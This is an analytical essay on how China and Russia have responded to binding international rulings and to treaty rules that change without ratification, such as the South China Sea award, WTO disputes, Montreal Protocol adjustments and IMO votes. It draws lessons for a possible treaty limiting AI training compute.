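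China's argument about negotiation relied mainly on a 2002 declaration in which it and the Southeast Asian states undertook to resolve their disputes through consultations. The tribunal held that the declaration was a political document, not a binding agreement, and that nothing in it ruled out other methods. China had some legal authority for a looser test, because arbitrators in a 2000 case about tuna fishing had held that a treaty could exclude the compulsory procedures by implication, but the South China Sea tribunal disagreed. Even under the looser test, China would have needed a binding agreement.

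The tribunal briefly rejected the charge of abuse. The convention allows one party to start an arbitration alone, so doing that cannot by itself be an abuse.

### Who decides whether the award is void

An error by the tribunal on one of these points would not by itself entitle China to ignore the award. Under Article 288(4), the tribunal settles any dispute over whether it has jurisdiction. Lawyers call this power *compétence de la compétence*, and without it a respondent could end any case by denying jurisdiction. Article 296 and Annex VII make the award final and require both parties to comply, with no appeal unless they have agreed to one in advance.

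In a statement collected in *States Supporting the Arbitration Award of 12 July 2016*, Australia's government argued that states that ratify the convention consent to its compulsory procedures "in full, not selectively". On this view, China agreed in 1996 to be bound by arbitration even if the arbitrators were wrong to think they had jurisdiction.

Under international law, an award can be void, for instance because the arbitrators plainly exceeded their powers. The International Court of Justice has twice considered such a claim, in 1960 over a boundary between Honduras and Nicaragua and in 1991 over one between Guinea-Bissau and Senegal. It upheld the award both times. China has not asked any court to annul the South China Sea award, and it would now need the Philippines' agreement to do so.

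*So-called "award" of South China Sea arbitration is null and void*, a July 2026 commentary from China Military Online, argues that an award's validity depends partly on whether it "withstands scrutiny of facts and laws". If the losing state does the scrutinizing, any award it considers wrong is invalid. China's 2016 joint declaration with Russia on consent and abuse also leaves open who decides, and both governments used a similar argument in 2025 when they declared the restored UN sanctions on Iran void.

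### The 2018 study

China never filed a defence, so the fullest version of its legal case came two years after the award, when the Chinese Society of International Law published *The South China Sea Arbitration Awards: A Critical Study* in the *Chinese Journal of International Law* in 2018. The study runs to more than 500 pages, is much more detailed than the position paper, and disputes the tribunal's jurisdiction and nearly every substantive finding.

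The society's most important argument is that China's claims rest on the Spratly Islands as a group, not on each reef. In its view, older customary law, which the convention left in place, lets a continental state treat an outlying archipelago as a single unit. The size of individual rocks would then matter much less, and China could claim a maritime zone from the whole group. That zone would overlap with the Philippines' zone, so the dispute would be about a boundary after all.

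Some states draw baselines around outlying island groups, as Denmark does around the Faroes. The tribunal considered this practice and found it insufficient to create a new rule of customary law. The convention allows baselines around whole archipelagos only for states that consist entirely of islands, such as Indonesia and the Philippines, and the tribunal thought this ruled them out for continental states such as China.

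Douglas Guilfoyle, an Australian specialist in the law of the sea, reviewed the study on the blog of the *European Journal of International Law* under the title "Taking the Party Line on the South China Sea Arbitration". The title is a little unfair to such a long study, but the society does support the government on all the main points. A larger weakness is that the argument appeared in a journal in 2018. A lawyer presenting it in The Hague in 2015 would have had to answer the tribunal's questions and a reply from the Philippines, and the tribunal might have changed some of its reasoning.

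### Conduct since 2016

China's statements rejecting the award have been much more uniform than its conduct was, at least at first. In *Tracking China's Compliance with the South China Sea Arbitral Award*, Ku and Mirasola (2016) divided the award into 15 rulings and found that China had clearly violated only four by September 2016. They classed its compliance with ten of the other eleven as uncertain. Many of the rulings concerned past events, such as a fishing ban in 2012, and required no further action.

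In October 2016, after the new Philippine president, Rodrigo Duterte, visited Beijing, China let Filipino fishermen return to Scarborough Shoal. Ku and Mirasola then judged that China was complying with the ruling on traditional fishing there. In Lawfare's *Assessing the South China Sea Arbitral Award after One Year*, Ku called this China's only meaningful step towards compliance. The Institute for Maritime and Ocean Affairs' *Countering China's Actions in the South China Sea* assessed the same year more favourably, finding that China's actions, though not its words, had largely stayed within the letter of the ruling. The two assessments are compatible, because a state can avoid new violations while leaving earlier ones in place.

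The institute dates the deterioration to late July 2017. *Failing or Incomplete*, a report card published three years after the award by the Asia Maritime Transparency Initiative (AMTI) in Washington, found China in compliance with two of 11 parts of the ruling and could not assess one more, which leaves eight that China was violating. Five years after the award, ICAS found that China's compliance in practice "varies greatly" from one finding to another. These studies divide the award differently, so their totals do not show a trend, but none of them found that China had given up Mischief Reef or its claim to historic rights.

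Confrontations have since become more violent. The Tribune's *On tenth anniversary, China sprays invective over South China Sea ruling* (2026) lists several. In June 2024 a Philippine sailor lost a thumb when Chinese coast guards boarded boats resupplying the marines at Second Thomas Shoal. In August 2025 a Chinese coast guard ship chasing a Philippine vessel near Scarborough Shoal collided with a Chinese destroyer. On 20 July 2026 Chinese coast guards at Second Thomas Shoal attacked Philippine navy personnel with wooden sticks.

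Do (2026) argues that China's conduct since the award has contributed to a wider pattern of other states balancing against it and cooperating on security in small groups, although the award isn't the only cause. This is a real disadvantage for China, but one it has evidently been willing to accept.

Duterte, who wanted Chinese investment, dismissed the award in 2021 as a piece of paper, but the Philippine government has relied on it under his successor. In July 2026 the Philippines deposited a chart of the waters around Scarborough Shoal with the UN and, according to The Maritime Executive's *Scarborough Shoal and the Philippines' Paper Trail in the South China Sea*, expressly linked the chart to the award. Global Times' *China firmly rejects Philippines' delimitation of so-called 'baselines of the territorial sea'* (2026) reported that China's foreign ministry rejected the chart as "illegal,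 null and void". Fulcrum's *The 2016 South China Sea Arbitration Award Did Not Fail* (2026) concedes that China "plainly did not" comply but finds that the award has changed the legal terms on which governments contest the sea.

### The tenth anniversary

On 12 July 2026 fourteen governments, including the Philippines, the United States, Japan, Australia and Britain, called the award "final, legally binding, and definitive" between China and the Philippines in their *Joint Statement on the Tenth Anniversary of the Philippines-China South China Sea* (German Federal Foreign Office, 2026). No other Southeast Asian government signed it, although Vietnam had told the tribunal in 2014 that it did not doubt the tribunal's jurisdiction. The United States signed although it is not a party to the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea.

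China's foreign ministry replied the same day with a statement, reproduced in China Military Online's *China issues statement on certain countries' playing up of 'South China Sea* (2026), that called the award "a worthless piece of paper". It accused the tribunal of violating state consent and *pacta sunt servanda*, the rule that states must perform their treaties. The tribunal had cited the same rule in 2016, when it told both parties to comply with the convention and the award. The ministry also said that China would accept no "imposed solution" on territory or sea boundaries.

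This last phrase covers only the two subjects that China considers outside its consent, and the ministry did not reject the convention's procedures for other disputes. Hong likewise argues that China objects only to compulsory procedures that exceed the parties' consent or ignore the effect on regional peace. The condition about peace is the more troubling of the two, because the convention contains no such exception and almost any ruling against a powerful state could raise tensions.

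### The United States and Russia as losing parties

China's defenders often reply that great powers generally behave this way. In 1984 Nicaragua sued the United States at the International Court of Justice for mining its harbours and supporting the Contra rebels. The United States had accepted the court's compulsory jurisdiction in 1946 and promised six months' notice before ending its acceptance. Three days before Nicaragua sued, the United States announced that, with immediate effect, its acceptance no longer covered disputes with Central American states.

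American lawyers appeared and contested jurisdiction. When the court ruled against them on that question in November 1984, the United States withdrew from the case and accused Nicaragua of misusing the court for political purposes. It ended its general acceptance of compulsory jurisdiction in 1985. The court held in June 1986 that the United States had violated the rules against force and intervention. Under the UN Charter, Nicaragua could ask the Security Council to enforce the judgment, but the United States vetoed a resolution calling for compliance. The United States never paid compensation, and a friendlier Nicaraguan government dropped the case in 1991.

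Russia's case is closer to China's because it arose under the same convention. In September 2013 activists from the *Arctic Sunrise*, a Dutch-registered Greenpeace ship, tried to climb a Russian oil platform in the Arctic. Russian forces seized the ship and detained the 30 people on board. The Netherlands started an Annex VII arbitration, and Russia refused to take part, citing its declaration excluding law enforcement disputes from arbitration. The arbitrators held that the convention's law enforcement exception covers only fisheries and marine research, and that a state cannot widen it by declaration.

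Russia ignored an international tribunal's order to release the ship and crew on a bond of 3.6 million euros, but its own courts freed the detainees on bail, an amnesty ended the prosecutions, and the ship left Russia in 2014. In 2017 the arbitrators awarded the Netherlands about 5.4 million euros. Two years later Russia paid 2.7 million euros in a settlement, without admitting that the award was binding.

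The three cases differ in how much the state would have had to give up to comply. Russia could end its case cheaply and without conceding the principle. The United States would have had to abandon a major policy, and did so only after a change of government in Nicaragua removed the reason for that policy. China would have to give up Mischief Reef, where it has built a runway, and a claim that its schools teach as part of national history.

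The political scientist Graham Allison claimed in *The Diplomat*, just before the 2016 award, that no permanent member of the Security Council had ever accepted a ruling it thought infringed its sovereignty or security. The record mostly supports him, though Britain signed a treaty in 2025 to hand the Chagos Islands to Mauritius after losing in several international forums. This record weakens the claim that China is unusually lawless, but it doesn't help China's legal argument. It is also a problem for anyone designing an AI treaty, because the states with the most advanced AI are among those least likely to accept an unwelcome judgment.

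### Compliance at the World Trade Organization

China has behaved differently at the WTO. WTO members can block the creation of a dispute panel, or the adoption of its ruling, only if all of them agree, including the one that asked for it, so in practice a member cannot escape a case. If it loses and does not comply within a reasonable time, the winner can ask for permission to retaliate, usually by raising tariffs.

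China appears in World Trade Organization (WTO) cases, hires experienced lawyers and appeals when it can. *Disciplining China's Trade Practices at the WTO* (2018), a paper from the Cato Institute, a free-market research organisation, counted 41 complaints against China on 27 separate matters, 22 of which were complete. China had done something to open its market further in all the completed matters except one, a complaint that nobody pursued. Some of these matters ended in settlements rather than rulings. By 2019, WTO panels and the Appellate Body had ruled against China on about a dozen matters, and China did not declare any of those rulings void.

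The disagreement is over how much the changes achieved, as some of the best-known cases show.

| Subject | Ruling | What China did | How full the compliance was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charges on imported car parts | 2008 | Ended the charges in 2009 | Little dispute |
| Imports of films and publications | 2009 | Changed some rules and raised its film quota from 20 to 34 a year in a 2012 deal | The United States considered it only partial |
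| Electronic payment cards | 2012 | Later opened the market to licence applications | An American card network received its first licence only in 2020 |
| Duties on American chicken | 2013 | Recalculated the duties, then ended them in 2018 | A second panel found the recalculated duties unlawful |
| Export limits on rare earths | 2014 | Ended the quotas and export duties in 2015 | Little dispute then, but China introduced export licensing on security grounds in 2025 |
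| Import quotas for grain | 2019 | Declared that it had complied | The United States disagreed and asked to retaliate in 2021 |

China usually amends a regulation that a WTO panel has condemned, often close to the deadline, but this doesn't always change how officials treat foreign companies. The legal scholar Timothy Webster called this pattern "paper compliance" in a 2014 article. The Office of the United States Trade Representative is harsher, complaining in its annual reports that China often keeps the underlying policy after changing the measure. It counts 27 American cases against China, with a win in every one that reached a decision.

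Both assessments seem right about different things. WTO panels rule on particular measures and cannot order a member to reform its economy, so a state that changes only the measure may have done all that the ruling required. The chicken and payment cases are stronger evidence against China because it was slow to change even the measures, or failed to change them.

The WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States has blocked new appointments, so a member can avoid a binding ruling simply by appealing the panel's report. In 2020 China joined the European Union and others in an alternative system of binding appeals by arbitration, renewing its advance consent when it could have let it lapse. But in 2023, after a panel ruled against its retaliatory tariffs on American goods, China appealed to the Appellate Body even though it could not hear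 the case. The United States, which is not part of the alternative system, had done the same earlier that year.

Territory is the obvious difference between WTO disputes and the South China Sea dispute, but treaty drafters can do more about the others. WTO rulings concern measures that a ministry can amend, give the losing state time to comply, and carry limited consequences if it doesn't. China also brings WTO cases of its own, so it has an interest in other members' compliance. It gains nothing comparable from the law of the sea tribunals, where it has never brought a case against another state.

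### Refusing a ruling and refusing a new rule

China's position is that its advance consent to arbitration had limits and that the tribunal exceeded them. It never argued that a state must consent afresh to each arbitration, and its 2006 declaration excluding certain disputes would have been pointless if it had thought so. But it also claimed the right to decide those limits itself, although the convention gives that decision to the tribunal. The case is therefore stronger evidence of China's attitude to outside interpreters of its consent than of its attitude to advance consent in general.

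The South China Sea award concerned things that China had already done and named it as the wrongdoer. China would have gained little by obeying, since no rival would have accepted a matching restraint in return. By contrast, if the conference of the treaty with a threshold of 10^26 operations lowered it to 10^25 over China's objection, the change would apply to future training runs, American as well as Chinese. China would have taken part in the vote, and if it refused to comply, its rivals would have a reason to abandon the limit too.

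China would also have narrower grounds for refusing a decision under a treaty that expressly lets a two-thirds majority change one number within a stated range. In the arbitration, China could contest what the dispute was really about, a question on which lawyers can disagree in good faith. It would find it hard to argue that a change within the treaty's range exceeded its consent. It could easily revive that argument if the conference used the same power to regulate something else, such as how companies deploy finished models.

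China might still disobey a new rule that it had opposed. Its rejection of the award was public, because everyone knows the ruling and can see the artificial island. But a government that disliked a lower threshold could formally accept it and secretly let a company exceed it, which would do more damage than an open objection. The other parties would then have to prove a violation, and if the treaty sent that dispute to compulsory arbitration, China could again deny jurisdiction.

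The WTO's remedy would be hard to copy. A government that loses sales can raise its own tariffs by a similar amount, and trade continues. If China exceeded a training limit, the equivalent response would be for the United States to exceed it too, which would defeat the treaty's purpose.

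## Technical treaties whose rules change without ratification

China and Russia already belong to treaties that let members change the rules without each country ratifying again. Four of these, on ozone, shipping, disease and chemical weapons, show how much advance consent each government has given and what it did when it disliked a change.

| Treaty and article | Majority needed if consensus fails | When a change takes effect | Can one state refuse it? |
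|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol, Article 2(9) | Two-thirds of those voting, with a majority of developing countries and a majority of the others | Six months after notice | No |
| MARPOL (ship pollution), Article 16 | Two-thirds of the parties voting | Usually 16 months or more after adoption, unless a third of the parties, or parties with half the world's tonnage, object | Yes |
| International Health Regulations, Articles 55 and 59 | Simple majority of the World Health Assembly | 12 months after notice | Yes, within ten months |
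| Chemical Weapons Convention, Article XV(5) | Two-thirds of the conference, if a state has objected | 180 days after notice of approval | No, but one objection sends the change to the conference |

### Adjusting the ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The Soviet Union ratified it in 1988, and Russia took over its membership. China joined in 1991.

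Extending the Montreal Protocol to a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. For a chemical already covered, the parties can tighten the limits through an "adjustment" under Article 2(9), which needs no ratification. An adjustment must be based on a scientific and technical assessment, which the parties commission at least every four years. According to the copy of the protocol published by METI, Japan's industry ministry, the secretariat sends the proposal to every party at least six months before the meeting. The parties must make "every effort" to agree by consensus and vote only as a last resort.

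Under the 1987 text of the Montreal Protocol, an adjustment needed a two-thirds majority that also accounted for at least half of the parties' consumption of the controlled chemicals. The 1990 London Amendment, published by the UN Environment Programme, replaced the consumption test with separate majorities of developing countries and of all other parties. China counts as a developing country under the protocol and Russia does not. Neither can block an adjustment alone, but developing countries can if most of them vote against it.

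Article 2(9)(d) of the Montreal Protocol, reproduced in *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*, makes decisions on adjustments "binding on all Parties". Parties cannot opt out, so a state that cannot accept an adjustment would have to leave the protocol, which requires a year's notice.

An adjustment can change just one number. In 1995 the parties lowered a percentage in the formula that capped developed countries' use of HCFCs, a group of chemicals used mainly as refrigerants, from 3.1 to 2.8, according to *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*. The United Nations' official notice to governments, *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996), said the change would take effect for all parties on 5 August 1996, six months after the notice. Lowering a training threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations would be the same kind of change, though a much larger one.

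### The 2007 decision on HCFCs

HCFCs replaced the more destructive CFCs in refrigerators and air conditioners, but they also damage the ozone layer. By 2007, China produced and used more of them than any other country. Under the rules then in force, developing countries did not have to limit their use until 2016 and could continue at the 2015 level until 2040, which gave them a reason to let consumption grow before the limit began.

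Several governments, including the United States, Argentina and Brazil, proposed faster cuts in March 2007, early enough to meet the six-month notice requirement. The parties agreed on an adjustment by consensus at their meeting in Montreal that September. The table below shows its effect on a hypothetical developing country that used an average of 1,000 tonnes a year in 2009 and 2010, the new baseline years.

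| Period | Limit under the old schedule | Limit after the 2007 adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| 2013–2014 | None | 1,000 tonnes |
| 2015 | None | 900 tonnes |
| 2016–2019 | Whatever the country used in 2015 | 900 tonnes |
| 2020–2024 | Same | 650 tonnes |
| 2025–2029 | Same | 325 tonnes |
| 2030–2039 | Same | 25 tonnes a year on average, to service existing equipment |
| From 2040 | Zero | Zero |

A 2007 adjustment to the Montreal Protocol required developed countries, including Russia, to cut their use of HCFCs by 75 per cent by 2010, instead of 65 per cent. The adjustment took effect on 14 May 2008, less than eight months after the meeting that adopted it, and no parliament had to approve it.

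China agreed partly because others would pay. In the same decision, the parties promised that the protocol's Multilateral Fund, which developed countries finance, would have "stable and sufficient" money to cover developing countries' agreed extra costs. In 2013 the fund's executive committee approved up to 385 million dollars for China to shut down its HCFC production. Chinese negotiators could probably have held out for a later date, so the adjustment shows that China will accept a binding change on terms it helped to set, but it is much weaker evidence that China would accept one imposed on it.

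The adjustment also depended on earlier, separate consent. A party has to follow adjusted limits on a chemical only if it has accepted the amendment that put the chemical under control. China accepted limits on HCFC use in 2003 and on production in 2010. After each ratification, only the numerical limits could change without another one.

The parties used an amendment when they took up a new subject, the control of HFCs, which warm the climate but do not damage the ozone layer. They adopted it in Kigali in October 2016. Russia accepted it in October 2020 and China in June 2021.

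### How China and Russia have kept to the ozone limits

The parties adopted adjustments at seven meetings between 1990 and 2018, always by consensus, so no state has had to obey an adjustment it voted against. Russia did, however, face one that it could not meet.

In Copenhagen in 1992, the parties to the Montreal Protocol moved the deadline for ending CFC production in developed countries from 2000 to 1996. The *Montreal Protocol Handbook* records that the Copenhagen adjustments bound all parties. Russia's economy was collapsing, and in 1995 its government asked for more time, but it does not seem to have argued that the new deadline didn't apply to it. The parties responded, over Russia's objection, with a decision that tied financial help to better reporting and restricted Russian exports of the chemicals. Russia kept making CFCs until the end of 2000, when it closed the plants with money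 from foreign donors, provided through the World Bank.

China's main difficulty came from companies that broke the rules. China had reported that it had stopped producing CFCs. In 2019, however, scientists used air measurements from South Korea and Japan to conclude that eastern China was responsible for 40 to 60 per cent of an unexpected rise in global emissions of one CFC since 2013. The Chinese authorities acknowledged some illegal production and increased inspections, and emissions later fell. Foreign scientists could detect the breach because the gas drifted across borders, but a secret AI training run would emit no such gas.

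### Tacit acceptance in shipping

The International Maritime Organization (IMO) is the UN agency for shipping. Its main treaty on pollution from ships, MARPOL, has annexes of technical rules that its members often change. China and Russia are parties to Annex VI, which covers air pollution.

A committee of member states first adopts a change by a two-thirds majority of the parties voting. It then sets a date, at least ten months away, on which members count as having accepted the change. Under an IMO resolution on Annex VI, for example, the parties would count as having accepted on 1 September 2025 unless a third of them, or parties with half of the world's merchant tonnage, objected first. The change takes effect six months after the acceptance date, so the process takes at least 16 months, according to *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025) by BIMCO,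 a shipowners' association.

The tonnage test gives extra weight to Liberia and Panama, where many foreign owners register their ships. A state that cannot block a change can still opt out by declaring that it does not accept the change or that the change needs its express approval. But ports in other states may still apply the rule to its ships, which makes opting out less useful.

MARPOL also has an older procedure, explicit acceptance, under which a change takes effect only after two-thirds of the parties, with at least half of the world's tonnage, have notified the IMO that they accept it. Lloyd's List's *US tries to hobble NZF with late bid to change acceptance rules* reports, citing the IMO's website, that most amendments adopted this way never entered into force.

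### China outvoted in 2011

In July 2011 the IMO's environment committee made energy-efficiency standards compulsory for new ships. Transport & Environment (2011), a Brussels campaign group, reported that Saudi Arabia forced a vote, which supporters won 49 to 5 with two abstentions. China voted against the standards, as did Brazil, Chile, Kuwait and Saudi Arabia.

China had also objected to the procedure. The IMO's *Report of the Marine Environment Protection Committee on its Sixty-Second Session* (2011) contains a statement by Brazil, based on a paper it had co-sponsored with China and nine other states. The sponsors complained that the committee meant to approve and adopt the text at a single session, when by custom it approved an amendment at one session and adopted it at a later one. Brazil called this "unprecedented and dangerous", particularly without consensus. The IMO's legal director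 advised that the two-session sequence was only a practice, and Australia said the proposal had followed the treaty's rules.

The *MEPC 62 Brief* (2011) from ABS, an American body that certifies ships, gave the start date as 1 January 2013. China does not appear to have opted out, and its shipyards have since built ships to the standards. This is probably the clearest case in which China lost a vote on a binding technical rule and then followed it. China had a commercial reason to comply, however, since a Chinese yard that ignored the rule would have had trouble selling ships to foreign owners.

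### The 2025 votes on a carbon price

The net-zero framework was a much more ambitious use of the same annex. It would set limits, tightening over time, on the greenhouse gases a ship emits per unit of energy, and would charge ships that exceeded them. *China's green shipping could thrive with global emissions deal* (Mao 2026) puts the charges at 100 dollars a tonne for missing the stricter target and 380 dollars for missing the looser one as well. The money would go into a fund that rewards clean ships and helps developing countries.

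The committee approved the draft in April 2025 by 63 votes to 16, with 25 abstentions. Sea and Job, a trade site, lists China in favour and Russia against. INTERTANKO's *IMO Global Net-Zero Framework (NZF) takes shape* (2025), a statement by an association of tanker owners, described the vote as a move away from the IMO's practice of building consensus. The United States stayed away from the meeting.

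Approval only sent the text forward for adoption, which would begin the tacit acceptance period. Adoption was due at a special session in London from 14 to 17 October 2025. On the second day the United States, backed by Saudi Arabia, asked the committee to use explicit acceptance instead. It argued that the slower procedure suited such a divisive measure, and accused supporters of using tacit acceptance to "stifle debate". Denmark, Canada, Australia, Kenya and the EU states wanted to keep tacit acceptance. Brazil objected that explicit acceptance "sometimes simply does not work", and India called the existing system crucial.

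Both sides had a reasonable point about the procedure. IMO members had used tacit acceptance for about fifty years, but mostly for changes that few of them disputed. BIMCO noted that the framework was more than a small adjustment and that several states doubted whether an anti-pollution treaty could create a fund, although the IMO's lawyers had advised that it could if the parties decided to. But the drafters had written fixed dates into the text assuming a 16-month wait, so with explicit acceptance some duties might have come due before the rules were in force.

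Lloyd's List reported that China, which had sided with the framework's supporters the day before, "appeared to favour explicit acceptance". The committee never voted on the question. On 17 October, Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn for a year, and the motion passed 57 to 49 with 21 abstentions, according to Lloyd's List's *IMO to delay Net-Zero Framework vote for one year*. China and Russia voted for the delay.

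| Vote | Result | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency standards, July 2011 | Adopted, 49 to 5 | Against | Not among the five against |
| Approval of the framework, April 2025 | Approved, 63 to 16 | For | Against |
| One-year adjournment, October 2025 | Carried, 57 to 49 | For | For |

Russia had opposed the framework throughout, so its vote to adjourn was unsurprising. China's vote is harder to interpret. The Maritime Executive's *IMO fails to adopt and adjourns for one year the Net-Zero Framework* counts China among the framework's open supporters before the session. Mao argues that the framework would serve China's interests, since China is the world's largest shipbuilder and could become a supplier of cleaner fuels. The United States had threatened sanctions and visa restrictions against governments that backed a global fee, and this may have influenced China, as well as India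 and Argentina, which also changed position. China may also have disliked a procedure in which its silence would commit it to a new international charge. Its reported preference for explicit acceptance suggests that this mattered, though stating that preference could equally have been a polite way to slow the measure down.

### No vote in 2026

After the adjournment, IMO secretary-general Arsenio Dominguez said that the convention contained both procedures but that he hoped to keep tacit acceptance, Argus Media reported. The United States renewed its demand in a March 2026 submission. Shipping Telegraph's *US wants IMO to scrap Net-Zero Framework after formal submission* quotes the US complaint that the tacit procedure assumes members' support "unless otherwise so stated".

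In a related argument, Russia joined Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and five others in insisting that any framework be consensus-based, according to National Law Review's *IMO Net-Zero Framework* (2026). S&P Global reports that the group also wanted no centrally set carbon price. China instead kept negotiating the framework's content. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Concludes Next Round of Net-Zero Discussions Still Divided* (2026) reports that a Chinese proposal on how to pay rewards to clean ships had broad support in September.

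The special session was due to resume on 4 December 2026, but the IMO gave that day to the regular committee. The committee could not adopt the text because members had circulated it for adoption at the special session. Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week* (2026) also reported that several delegations had raised the new objection that compulsory contributions of any kind fall outside Annex VI. If that argument prevailed, no majority, however large, could adopt the charge by tacit acceptance.

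The committee agreed on the outline of a weaker package. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) describes an option that would let shipping companies invest in decarbonisation projects and earn a return, instead of having to pay into the fund as under the original framework. The article lists China among the original framework's backers. Under the outline, the rules would take effect in 2029. According to Arab News' *UN maritime agency delays adopting plan to decarbonize ships*, members are expected to consider approving a text in April 2027 and adopting it that October.

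*Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (Gao, 2026) reports that Dominguez did not force a vote because he thought a decision taken at the expense of unity could complicate the later work on guidelines and verification. Supporters may not have had the two-thirds they needed anyway. But Dominguez's wider point was that members who lose a vote still have to help carry out the result.

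### The health regulations

The International Health Regulations require states to report serious disease outbreaks to the World Health Organization (WHO) and to maintain the ability to detect them. The WHO's assembly of member states can amend the regulations by a simple majority, but in practice it seeks consensus. Each government can reject an amendment or enter a reservation before a deadline, so this is also a system of tacit acceptance with an opt-out.

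In 2022 the World Health Assembly cut the period for rejecting future amendments to the International Health Regulations from 18 months to ten, without requiring states to ratify the change. Iran, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Slovakia rejected the cut, so they kept the 18-month period for the next amendments.

Those amendments, adopted by consensus on 1 June 2024, introduced a new alert level called a "pandemic emergency", a committee to help states carry out the regulations, and a duty for states to name a national authority for them. They took effect for most states on 19 September 2025. The United States, which was already leaving the WHO, rejected them in July 2025, and Italy also rejected them.

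Neither China nor Russia blocked the consensus. China supported the amendments and does not appear to have rejected them. Russia's position is less clear, including whether it entered a rejection or reservation before the deadline. Russia was less supportive of the companion treaty, the WHO Pandemic Agreement. When a committee of the assembly voted on the agreement in May 2025, China was among the 124 states in favour and Russia was one of 11 that abstained. Because the agreement needs ratification, Russia could stay out without voting against it.

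These amendments were easy to tolerate because the regulations give the WHO little power over a member. WHO officials cannot enter a country without permission, and the new committee can advise but not punish. In July 2021 China refused a WHO plan for a second study of the origins of COVID-19 that would have included audits of laboratories in Wuhan, and the regulations gave the WHO no way to compel China to accept it.

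### Adding Novichok to the chemical weapons schedules

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans all chemical weapons. Its schedules list the chemicals that states must declare and open to inspection. Schedule 1 has the strictest controls, because its chemicals have few peaceful uses. The parties can change the schedules by a simplified procedure reserved for administrative and technical matters, while an ordinary amendment needs ratification and fails if any state votes against it.

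Under the simplified procedure, the 41-member Executive Council recommends whether to adopt a proposal. If no state objects within 90 days of a favourable recommendation, the change is approved. One objection sends the proposal to the conference of all the parties, which can adopt it by a two-thirds vote if consensus fails, so a state can delay a change but cannot opt out of it.

In March 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian military intelligence officer, and his daughter in Salisbury, England, with a Novichok nerve agent. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it. The Soviet Union had developed Novichok agents in secret, and they were not in the schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention. In October 2018 the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of them to Schedule 1. Russia then proposed its own list, which included other nerve agents called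 carbamates.

The council backed the Western proposal in January 2019 and failed to agree on the Russian one the next month. Russia then objected to the Western proposal within the 90 days, so it went to the conference. Russia later dropped a disputed group of chemicals from its own list, and on 27 November 2019 the conference adopted both proposals by consensus, which China joined. The changes were the first additions to the schedules and took effect for every party on 7 June 2020.

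Russia thus accepted new declaration and inspection duties on a subject highly embarrassing to it, after using its one procedural right and gaining its own additions in return. If it had refused any compromise, the Western states could have sought a two-thirds majority, as they had successfully done in 2018 on attributing chemical attacks, over Chinese and Russian opposition. That possibility probably made a deal more attractive to Russia.

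The added duties were modest. Using Novichok as a weapon was already illegal, and Russia maintained that it had no Novichok programme to declare. The schedules can also omit chemicals closely related to the listed ones. When the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned in August 2020, international inspectors found a nerve agent that was similar to the newly listed ones but not on the schedules.

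### Who approves a change in China

Under Russia's treaties law, parliament approves an organisation's power to make binding decisions once, when it ratifies the treaty. China's rules are less explicit. Under its 1990 law on the procedure for concluding treaties, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress ratifies treaties and important agreements, including any that conflict with Chinese statutes. The State Council, China's cabinet, approves many lesser agreements and decides whether to accept certain multilateral ones. Under Article 19, China follows a comparable procedure to amend or leave a treaty.

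The 1990 law does not mention tacit acceptance. The State Council's 2022 regulations on concluding treaties, in force since 1 January 2023, govern the work of ministries in more detail and give the foreign ministry a coordinating role. It is less clear how they treat a change that binds China because nobody objected. They rank below the 1990 law in any case, so they cannot take a decision away from the Standing Committee.

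Chinese officials could read Article 19 in two ways. If it covers every change to a treaty's text, a new limit under a treaty that the Standing Committee ratified should go back to the Standing Committee, or at least to the State Council, before the deadline for objecting. If it covers only amendments that China itself concludes, the Standing Committee approved the amendment procedure when it ratified the treaty, and the responsible ministry can apply the result. Shipping practice looks closer to the second reading, because the transport authorities routinely announce and apply IMO amendments. On either reading, the new limit would bind China internationally.

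China's ratification of the Stockholm Convention, which covers toxic chemicals that persist in the environment, suggests that the Standing Committee does care about the difference between tacit and express acceptance. The convention adds chemicals to its lists by tacit acceptance, but a state may declare on joining that additions will bind it only if it expressly accepts them. The Standing Committee made that declaration when it ratified the convention in June 2004, and Russia did the same in 2011. In 2009 the parties listed nine more chemicals. The Standing Committee approved them in August 2013, and they became binding on China in March 2014, about three and a half years later than on states that had accepted them tacitly.

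China and Russia could have accepted changes to the Stockholm Convention's lists tacitly, but both chose to require their fresh consent. Neither state had this choice under the Montreal Protocol or for the chemical weapons schedules. To join those treaties, they had to accept the procedure for changing the rules. Their membership is therefore limited evidence that they favor rules that change without ratification.

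### What made these procedures acceptable

All four procedures apply to a subject that the state has already accepted. The parties to the Montreal Protocol can use an adjustment to cut the permitted amount of a controlled refrigerant, but not to regulate a new one. In the shipping dispute, China complied with efficiency standards after losing the 2011 vote on them, but it hesitated over the procedure in 2025, when the planned additions to the same annex, a worldwide charge and a fund, were closer to the limit of such a power. Scope may not fully explain China's different responses, because the two cases also differ in other ways, including American pressure in 2025.

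The changes are also technical, so experts can say a good deal about whether they are justified. Article 2(9) requires an assessment before any adjustment, and the head of the chemical weapons organisation evaluates each proposal for the schedules. Politics still affected the Novichok negotiations, but expertise gave governments something to argue about besides each other's motives. The technical subject also limited what the changes demanded of China and Russia. None required either country to give up a military capability that it admitted having, and China received payment for the change that was most expensive for it.

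Members usually decide by consensus even where they could vote. This may mean that the treaties prove little about majority rule, because members drop or weaken any proposal that a powerful state strongly opposes. The shipping talks of December 2026 fit this interpretation well, although the most influential state there was the United States. Alternatively, the right to vote may matter even when nobody uses it, because a government that knows it can lose will settle earlier. The Novichok compromise fits this interpretation better. China's defeat in 2011 is the only clear case here of either state following a new binding rule after voting against it, and a single rule that cost little to follow is weak evidence.

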